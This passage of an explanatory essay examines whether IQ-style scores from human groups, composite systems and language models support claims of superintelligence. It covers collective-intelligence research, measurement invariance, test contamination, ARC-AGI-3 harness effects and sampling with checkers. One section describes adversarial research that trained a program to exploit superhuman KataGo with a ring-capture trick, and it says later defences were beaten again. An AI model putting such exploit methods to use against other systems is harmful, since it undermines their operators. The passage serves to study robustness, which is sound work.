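A fair test of the platform would randomly assign people from one pool to several arrangements, with the same pay, time limit and checks for guessing. The arrangements would include a single vote of all 35, seven subgroups that talk without agents, and a vote weighted by each person's stated confidence. On the Raven's puzzles, Blanchard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the pairs' accuracy and their confidence, so weighting by confidence might recover part of the 13 points without any conversation. The researchers should also compare each group with its strongest member, whom they pick beforehand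 on a separate test, because picking the top scorer afterwards would reward luck along with skill.

### Whether groups have a general intelligence

Even a group that won fairly on Raven's matrices might not do well on other mental tasks. A person's score helps predict their performance on other tasks because of the general factor, *g*. A group's score could do the same only if groups had a general factor of their own.

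In a 2010 paper in *Science*, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a general intelligence factor for groups. They gave 192 small groups a varied set of tasks, including Raven's matrices, brainstorming uses for a brick, moral reasoning and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in performance. That is within the usual range for individuals.

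Surprisingly, the average intelligence of a group's members correlated only weakly with *c* (about 0.15). Groups scored higher when members were good at reading other people's emotions and took more equal turns in conversation. If this is right, a group's ability depends partly on how its members work together, and software that improves the conversation, as Thinkscape is meant to, could raise performance on many tasks at once.

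Bates and Gupta (2016) tried to reproduce the result in *Smart groups of smart people* and traced collective intelligence to the members' IQs. According to an online forum's summary of the paper, individual IQ explained around 80 per cent of the differences between groups across three studies with 312 people. The exact share is uncertain because the studies covered only about a hundred groups.

Later reviews have not settled the dispute. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 14 studies with 1,359 groups of two to six people. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced *c* in every attempt, while every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. In the studies that measured it, the correlation between *c* and performance on a further task was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the differences between groups. The correlation for members' average IQ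 was only 0.06, but that estimate came from just five samples, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the average correlation at 0.28. Rowe and colleagues advised organisations to keep using individual IQ tests until there was better evidence for *c*.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-authored, reached the opposite conclusion. It used data from 22 studies with 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The results line up so closely with who ran the study that there is good reason for more independent replications, though this doesn't prove that either side is wrong. The teams may have used different tasks, and the choice of tasks seems to matter a great deal.

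*High-performing teams* describes a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues in which the factor held only for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. On ill-structured tasks, which involve planning, conflict or creativity, no single factor accounted for group performance. Raven's matrices are about as well structured as a task can be. The problems that Rosenberg wants large organisations to solve with Thinkscape are open-ended, so a puzzle score is least useful for predicting how well groups would solve them.

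It isn't clear that any of this carries over to groups of 35 in a text chat. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* supports a general factor in small groups, both online and face to face. But Blanchard and colleagues report that another team found no dominant factor in groups that communicated by text. Testing the same Thinkscape groups on many different tasks would answer the question directly.

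### A pathway, and the work that followed

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the technology "may provide a viable pathway" to collective superintelligence, and they point to larger groups and to problems more complex than an IQ test. They never said that a group with an IQ of 128 was superintelligent, so criticizing the score as a failed proof of superintelligence would miss their claim. A fairer question is whether their results give much reason to expect the technology to lead to superintelligence.

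Results outside IQ testing are encouraging but uneven. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) asked 241 people to estimate the number of gumballs in a photographed jar. Rosenberg later reported that the average individual was off by 55 per cent, the pooled survey by 25 per cent and the Thinkscape conversation by 12 per cent. That is a large improvement on the standard method of averaging, but one jar is not enough to establish how often it would happen.

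Fantasy sports, in which contestants pick real players and score points from their performance, gave smaller gains. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) had groups of 25 to 30 people choose football players for 11 weeks, and the groups outperformed 66 per cent of the people who answered a survey. Luck plays a much bigger part in sport than in matrix puzzles, so even an excellent group would struggle to reach the 97th percentile. Still, these contests are closer to the decisions that companies face, and the groups did well on them, but not exceptionally.

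Newer versions add AI agents that contribute their own facts and arguments. In a 2024 baseball experiment that Rosenberg describes, groups of 25 fans with such agents reached the 73rd percentile over ten weeks, and 87 per cent of participants agreed that the agents' information had made their decisions stronger. The experiment used a different sport and different people from the football study, so the seven extra percentile points can't be credited to the agents. Adding agents also makes the source of an answer harder to trace than in the IQ study, where all the ideas were supposed to come from people.

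Rosenberg's 2025 chapter extends the plan to video meetings, to thousands of participants, and to an avatar that people could question about an earlier group's conclusions. He still aims for a mixed group that exceeds every member, human or AI, while human values stay part of the decision. This standard is much lower than Bostrom's for collective superintelligence, which has to exceed every existing cognitive system. Three friends exceed every member at a pub quiz if they score more points together than any of them could have scored alone.

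*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, also published in 2025 by Rosenberg, Schumann, Woolley and colleagues, compared brainstorming on Thinkscape with brainstorming in an ordinary chat room. Two groups of about 75 people each thought up new uses for surplus traffic cones and toilet plungers, with one task in each setting and the order reversed for the second group. Of the 147 people who answered a survey afterwards, 75 per cent preferred Thinkscape, and majorities found it more productive and better at bringing out good answers. The experiment measured how participants felt about the conversation, and nobody rated the ideas. The paper describes the earlier IQ of 128 as "gifted" by most metrics and leaves the test of collective superintelligence to future studies.

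## What a test built for humans measures in a machine

Psychologists use matrix puzzles, in which a person picks the missing figure in a grid, because the score helps predict how well that person will do at other things, such as school or work. The third premise of the argument from a test score to superintelligence assumes that scores also help predict how well machines and composite systems will do at other tasks.

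Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users want it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on tests of language models, points out that a model that does well on a valid test of intelligence is in some sense intelligent. A high score on an invalid test may be irrelevant or misleading. Validity also depends on who takes the test. An English spelling test that is valid in England would mostly measure who has learned English if it were given in France.

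### Why a puzzle score is informative about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, *g*, to explain why scores on different mental tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later findings. The correlations are overwhelmingly positive across populations and cultures, and a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. When researchers extract *g* from different sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts job performance and educational attainment.

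A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that scores on a matrix test and a vocabulary test, both on the IQ scale, have a correlation of 0.5 among adults. For a person with a matrix score of $x$, the expected vocabulary score is

$$100+0.5\times(x-100)$$

Someone who scores 145 on the matrix test should therefore score about 122 on vocabulary, and about two thirds of such people would score between 110 and 135. The matrix score gives some information about a person's vocabulary, even though the test has no vocabulary questions. But 122 is far below 145. Even among people, an extreme score on one test doesn't imply extreme scores on the others, so the fifth premise (that the ability extends across domains) would need more support than *g* can give it.

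Psychologists disagree about why the tests correlate. Some think a single mental capacity underlies them all. Others think the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small processes, or that abilities help one another develop. The prediction works under any of these theories, as long as the person belongs to the population in which researchers measured the 0.5 correlation. A system built differently doesn't belong to that population, so the formula gives no basis for predicting its vocabulary.

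### A 960-line program with an average IQ

A student project shows that a test score can completely lose its wider meaning. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of Perl code that took roughly a quarter of a semester's work.

The two researchers had noticed that most IQ questions come in a handful of formats. Their program searched each question for keywords. If it found words such as "insert", "number" and "sequence", it treated the question as a number series. It then checked whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, grew by a fixed multiple, or formed a Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. For 7, 10, 13, 16 it would find a step of 3 and answer 19. For questions that ask for letters that complete one word and begin another, the program tried possibilities from a list of 25,143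 words until one fitted.

Sanghi and Dowe's program had no code for picture puzzles, number matrices, comparisons or odd-one-out questions. When a test included one of these with $n$ options, they credited the program with $1/n$ of a point, the average result of guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read.

The program scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve tests, with an average of 96.27, and scored above 100 on eight of them. The average is somewhat inflated because eight of the twelve tests were by one psychologist, Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 105 on those. It scored 108, 84, 60 and 59 on the other four. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on tests that focus on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that need general knowledge or an understanding of language.

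The program scored 96, but it could only continue number series and fill gaps in words. Its score doesn't show that it could do a job, or other things a person with that score can do, such as follow a conversation, cook dinner or learn a card game from a friend.

*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) was a reply to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had proposed giving a battery of IQ tests to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. The paper explained that the Perl program was never meant to be an intelligent machine, and that its relative success showed how much IQ tests take for granted. They don't test for important abilities that almost all humans share. Those abilities, such as understanding the instructions, would do little to tell people apart, but a machine may lack any of them.

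Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also considered ways to rescue the tests. Testers could keep only the questions that current machines fail, but the test would then work like a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. Such a test separates people from the machines of a particular year. It has no special connection with intelligence, and testers have to replace it whenever machines improve.

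The strength of a question's dependence on *g*, which psychologists call its *g* loading, is calculated from human scores and doesn't show what a high score means in a machine. Using the questions with the highest loadings is still a more promising idea, and it fits the fact that machines are very good at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading in people. But simple programs can also complete a series, a task with a high loading, and the machines of the time couldn't read distorted letters, a task that presumably has a very low loading.

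The Perl program shows only that a machine can get an average IQ score with almost no ability elsewhere. Today's language models can write essays and computer programs, so their abilities are clearly broader. But the evidence for that breadth is the essays and programs themselves, and an IQ score adds little to that evidence and can't substitute for it.

### When the same score means the same ability

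Measurement invariance is the condition that the same score reflects the same ability in two kinds of test-taker. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, set out its formal definition. Let $X$ be the answers to a test, $\xi$ the ability behind them, and $k$ the kind of test-taker, such as human or machine. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability $y$,

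$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,k)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

where $F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once the ability of a test-taker is known, it shouldn't help to know whether the test-taker is a person or a machine. With the Perl program it helps enormously. A person with a score near 100 will usually solve some of the number series and some of the picture puzzles. The program solved most of the series it met and none of the pictures.

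To check for invariance, researchers often use a simpler model of each question $i$:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ reflects how easy the question is, $\lambda_i$ is its loading (how strongly the answer depends on the ability), and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The researchers estimate these values separately in each population. If the loadings differ, the test may be flawed, or the ability itself may work differently in the two populations.

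This method needs many test-takers of each kind, which is a problem for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous, because there is no natural population of machines to sample and anyone can write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) extends the point to swarms and hybrids, which also need more general tests than those made for people. Uplift's mASI was a single system with its own mediators, so it provides only one row of data, which is not enough to estimate a loading.

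A single system's mistakes can still give some evidence of how it reached its score. If it misses questions that nearly all people with the same total get right, it probably reached that total in a different way. The mASI got a full score, so there are no mistakes to examine.

Questionnaires written for humans have failed badly when given to language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The models' scores didn't match their behavior in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which merely rephrasing the prompts produced nearly opposite personality profiles from the same model.

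These results are only indirect evidence about reasoning tests. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, so small changes of wording can affect responses more than they can on a matrix puzzle. Sühr and colleagues also examine a personality test rather than an ability test. Their work gives good reason to check invariance before comparing a machine's IQ with a person's, but it doesn't show how the check would turn out.

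A machine that fails the check may still be as able as its score suggests. Sanghi and Dowe remark that an intelligent person who speaks no English would struggle with an English IQ test, and a model that can't process images would fail a page of matrix puzzles, however well it reasoned. Groups of people may differ from individuals in a subtler way. Discussion helps most with questions whose answers people recognise once somebody explains them, so a group could find different questions hard from those its members struggle with alone.

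### Leaked questions and training for the format

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. Suppose a model can really solve a share $p$ of the questions on a test and has memorised the answers to a share $c$. If the memorised questions are of average difficulty, its expected score is

$$c+(1-c)\,p$$

On the invented 30-question test, with an average of 18 correct answers and a standard deviation of 4, a model that can solve 60 per cent of the questions would score an IQ of 100. If it has also memorised the answers to 40 per cent of the test, it should get about 22.8 right, which raises its IQ score to 118 without any improvement in reasoning.

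One way to look for this effect is to give a model both published and unpublished questions. Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott, uses an online test from Mensa Norway and a second test that has stayed offline. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 136 on the public test and about 116 on the offline one. Those scores are at roughly the 99th and 86th percentiles, so only the public result could support calling the model a genius. Newer models have since replaced o3, and leaked answers may not explain the whole gap, because two tests with different norms can give different results even for a person.

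Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues found a similar contrast in *SuperARC*, where language models had to find the rules behind sequences of numbers. The models did much better on ordinary whole numbers than on strings of zeros and ones. The researchers think the models had memorised formulas for familiar whole-number sequences. That is plausible, though these sequences may also have had more obvious rules.

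Training aimed at a test's format is harder to detect, because it can raise a score without any leaked answers. A developer could generate a million new matrix puzzles and train a model on them until it solved almost any puzzle of that type. The model would have a real skill that carried over to unpublished questions, but its score would no longer predict much about anything else. The Perl program is an extreme case, because Sanghi and Dowe built it around the common formats and it passed tests that were new to it. It didn't rely on memorised answers, but its scores are almost as uninformative about intelligence as scores from a memorised answer key.

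Developers have strong reasons to do both. Krakauer points out that AI laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks (the standard tests for AI), creating a feedback loop that human testing lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for measuring human-level AI, recommends rephrasing the questions or using similar but distinct ones as a defence. These small changes can expose memorised answers. To expose training for the format, a tester has to put the same reasoning into a form that the developer did not expect, such as a word problem that asks for the rule of a matrix.

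### Superhuman play with a gross weakness

A test score is an average over the questions on the test, so a system can score very well and still make terrible mistakes on rare kinds of question. The best-known example is KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays better than the strongest humans. In 2022 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave tried to beat it by training a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, solely to find positions that KataGo handled badly.

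Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although amateurs could beat the program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo didn't react to the danger until it was too late, a mistake that a decent human player would be unlikely to make. Strong human players could learn the trick, and one member of the team used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

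KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested that defence and two others, including a program based on a different type of neural network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks. But the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, and these again won most of their games.

KataGo remains superhuman in ordinary play, and the attacks did not prove it weak. They were also a harsher test than any human player faces, because nobody can freeze a champion and play millions of games against the copy. Human champions may well have blind spots that nobody has found. The attacks matter for the fifth premise because they show the limits of generalizing from average performance. KataGo's record against human opponents did not reveal the weakness that the attacks exploited, even within a single game with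 fixed rules. A record on matrix puzzles is a much weaker basis for conclusions about science, negotiation and everything else that Bostrom's definition covers.

### The common factor in AI benchmarks

A defender of the fifth premise can reasonably answer that AI models have a general factor too. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and the pattern is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac examined 591 models on 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews their results and reports an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.73, with the general factor accounting for 65.6 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the general factor accounted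 for 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer got 90 per cent, though with only 19 models and five benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI relies on this regularity in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

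where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This has a real advantage over a test like the one Uplift took. When models reach the top of one benchmark, Epoch can add harder ones and continue the same scale, so the index has no fixed maximum. The formula, however, assigns every model a single number whether or not a single ability produced its scores.

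The common factor could arise in several ways. If all the pupils in a school, aged five to sixteen, were tested on spelling and on throwing a ball, the two scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. The correlation would be weaker among ten-year-olds alone. AI models also come in generations, and later ones are better at nearly everything. Krakauer warns that this inflates the correlations, as may training on similar internet text. Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe what the benchmarks measured as achievement, which is closer to what a person has learned than to skill with unfamiliar problems.

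The factor can still help with prediction. A new language model that does very well on five benchmarks will probably do well on a sixth, whether the cause is a shared ability or shared training data. To that extent, the premise is better supported for ordinary language models than for the Perl program.

The factor may also have become weaker. Krakauer divided the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between early 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent over the following months, and 64 per cent from September 2024, when models trained for long chains of reasoning arrived. That would fit a split between models that excel at reasoning and those that excel at recall. But the last group contains four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that four can't confirm it. (With only four models, the first factor has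 to explain at least a third of the variation, whatever their scores are.)

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a much larger set of results, from 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and compared how the models ranked on each benchmark. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with the ranking from a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. This supports the idea of one broad factor, but it also means that high scores on reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks are far from independent evidence of breadth.

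Safety benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Those presented as measuring the same property often agreed only weakly, perhaps because their designers understood the property differently. One well-known test of social bias seems to have been mislabeled, since it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues also found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, sometimes made two benchmarks agree more than a shared subject did.

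Desai and colleagues' choice of benchmarks leaves a larger gap. They left out tests that need human judges, so that scoring could be automatic, and tasks with more than one exchange, to reduce computation. Both choices were sensible for that study, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, which nobody can score by matching an answer to a key. The benchmark studies offer strong evidence of a common factor in tasks with checkable answers and very little evidence either way about other tasks. In one of the reviews of collective intelligence, human groups showed a general factor on well-structured tasks but not on open-ended ones. Something similar could be true of AI models, but language models differ so much from groups of people that this result is only a reason to test for it.

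The forecast is even less reliable for a composite system. The correlations come from models built in broadly similar ways and tested on many tasks. A team can raise one score by adding software, such as a program that checks matrix answers, without changing any other ability. The obvious remedy is to run the same system, unchanged, on tests its builders did not have in mind.

### Three attempts at a better test

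Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure breadth directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they divide that person's abilities into ten areas, including knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and speed. The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Each area contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

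GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more interesting than its total. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a simple sum can hide such a gap, since a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. They also object to counting some common workarounds, such as feeding the model a huge record of past events at every step. It is debatable whether that objection applies to a composite system, because its builders can reasonably reply that a notebook is part of the system, just as the mediators were part of Uplift.

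The test has the same ceiling effect as the matrices, which limits its value as evidence of superintelligence. A highly proficient adult would score 100 per cent without a machine, so any composite system that includes such an adult could pass by letting that person answer. The test is more useful for refuting claims of superintelligence than for supporting them, because a low score in one area shows where the system falls short of an ordinary person.

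François Chollet, an AI researcher, had proposed a different approach in a 2019 paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that a benchmark score measures skill, and that developers can buy skill with enough training data. Intelligence, in his view, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and sums, his formula looks roughly like this:

$$\text{intelligence}\approx\text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

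Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from what the system has already encountered, and priors are the knowledge built into it from the start. The Perl program would do badly, because almost everything it could do relied on priors its programmers had typed in. Chollet designed a set of grid puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI tests, in which a solver sees a few examples of an unfamiliar rule and must apply it to a new grid.

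Chollet's measure deals well with memorised answers and with training for a format, but it is hard to apply in full. Nobody can add up the experience of a model that has read much of the internet. If the system includes people, it isn't clear which of their experience to count, since a mediator may bring forty years of it to the first puzzle. The formula also leaves out the amount of computing used, although ARC-AGI scores depend partly on the harness and the budget. A more basic limitation for testing superintelligence is that the formula measures how efficiently a system learns, not how capable it is. A very efficient learner could score well while still knowing almost nothing, and an AI that surpassed all human experts in every field after extremely inefficient training could score poorly despite meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

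SuperARC, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, is explicitly a test for artificial superintelligence. It avoids human norms altogether. The researchers give a system short sequences and ask for a formula or program that reproduces each one. If the system finds a description much shorter than the sequence, they reason, it must have understood the pattern and can predict how it continues. The score for the main version is

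$$\varphi=\delta_1\rho_1+\frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10}+\frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the share of answers that give a correct and genuine rule, $\rho_2$ the share that correctly list where the ones occur, and $\rho_3$ the share that just print the sequence back. Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and rewards compression.

On strings of zeros and ones, the best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all scored 0.000 because every one of their answers was wrong. A program that only copied the question would score about 0.008, higher than all three. These models could probably copy a short string. They may have tried real rules and failed, which the formula gives a lower score than copying, so the ranking of the language models partly reflects how each approached the task.

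The only perfect score, 1.000, went to the mathematical methods on which the researchers had based the test, and they say these succeed by design. The methods search very large numbers of tiny programs for ones that produce a given string, but they can't write a letter or plan a journey. If a perfect SuperARC score proved superintelligence, a specialised tool for short sequences would already qualify, just as the Perl program would qualify as a person of average intelligence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concede that a system could excel on their test and still lack common sense and social intelligence. The senior author, Hector Zenil, also has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded a company that applies "superintelligence" to healthcare, according to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the university's announcement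 of an earlier version.

In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo and a colleague built the C-test, an intelligence test made up of series questions. They calculated each question's difficulty from the length of the shortest program that generates the series. People's scores correlated strongly with their IQ. The 960-line Perl program later scored slightly better than humans on the same test.

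## How much of a score comes from the harness and the budget

The same AI model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software around it, called the harness. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of these tests. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another. Readers need to know what the harness did to judge the argument's fourth premise, which is that a score reflects the system's own thinking and not the selection of its answers or the size of its budget.

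### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should help little.

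A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, defines the score for one level as

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human baseline and $a$ is the number of actions the AI took. If people need 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100 per cent to the average. Only moves in the game count as actions. A model may therefore consider a thousand plans before it presses a key, at no cost to its score.

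For the baseline, ten members of the public try each game once, and $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among those who finish the level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, written when the test came out, describes a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players. The choice of baseline greatly affects the score because the formula squares the ratio. If the median player needs 20 actions and the second-best needs 14, an AI that takes 20 gets 100 per cent under the newer median rule and 49 per cent under the older one.

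### One model in two harnesses

A game may take hundreds of moves, and the model receives a new request for each one. The information it has from earlier moves depends on the harness.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a summary (compaction). Suppose the model works out at move 40 that a red block opens a door. With the Standard harness, it has to write this down or work it out again, while with the Provider Adapter, its reasoning is still available at move 41.

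ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
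| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less than the Standard harness at every setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. Weaker runs often cost more, probably because a model that can't work out a game keeps making moves.

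ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and the human testers took. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. These figures are better evidence of superhuman play than the 99.9 per cent score, which can't rise much further however few actions Astra takes. But the baseline is the median player who finished a level, from a group not selected for skill at puzzles, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra beats the best human players.

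### What OpenAI claimed

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The results table lists scores of 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world use.

Sol's 7.8 per cent came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports this and says that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still eightfold.

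At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. When it released the test, it had also said that a full score would not prove AGI. The test's games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas real problems are often open-ended.

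Astra seems to have improved a great deal in some areas and hardly at all in others, so its progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to its progress elsewhere. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. That was the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI's table shows large gains outside games. On one set of scientific tasks, for example, Astra scored 64.6 per cent and Sol 22.4 per cent.

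### Whether the harness counts as help

ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, and a harness can contain a lot of human intelligence. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying the moves of human players.

Less extreme harnesses can have a similar effect. In the foundation's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a specially engineered harness helps on familiar games without making the model better at unfamiliar ones.

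OpenAI presented the opposing case in July 2026, before Astra's release, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. When researchers kept GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The harness ARC Prize used at the time also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so Sol was losing its earlier observations as well as its reasoning.

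OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, and it trains its models to work with them. It argues that a test without them measures a setup that few customers use. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is good, and the comparison with human testers strengthens it. A person at move 41 remembers what she was thinking at move 40, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect. However, a model in the Standard harness can write notes, although the human testers had no scratch pad.

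The replay program contains the solutions, and a harness built for ARC-AGI-3 may contain strategies for its games. The Provider Adapter contains neither, and its memory features would be just as useful in a long coding job. ARC Prize also ran the adapter on the semi-private games, which it doesn't publish. The 99.9 per cent is therefore a fair score for Astra with its usual memory, and the suspicion about Uplift, whose mediators could have solved the puzzles themselves, doesn't apply to it. The 62.7 per cent is still the right figure for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize tested in the same plain interface.

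TNW objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. The objection is only partly right because, as TNW acknowledges, any developer who uses Astra can turn on the features that system used. But a company that builds a product without them may get much weaker performance than the headline suggests.

Some harnesses have raised a weaker model's score just as high. TNW reports that one from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, advertises 99.95 per cent with the same model. That figure is the vendor's own and most likely comes from the public games, since outsiders can't download the semi-private ones. The replay program also gets 100 per cent on the public games. If either result holds on unpublished games, a score near 100 will do little to distinguish a strong model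 from a weaker one in a good harness.

### Sampling and selection

A harness can also ask a model the same question many times and return one of the answers. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts include at least one right answer is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

or 99.4 per cent. But the user needs a single answer. If the harness picks one of the 100 at random, it is still right only 5 per cent of the time. The whole gain depends on having some way to recognise the right answer.

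With a perfect checker, the system would be right 99.4 per cent of the time. Most checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every right answer and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the harness returns an accepted answer at random. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right on one attempt, the returned answer is right with a probability of about

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

For $p=0.05$, a system whose checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers is right about 84 per cent of the time. With the same model and number of attempts, a checker that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers lowers this to about 34 per cent.

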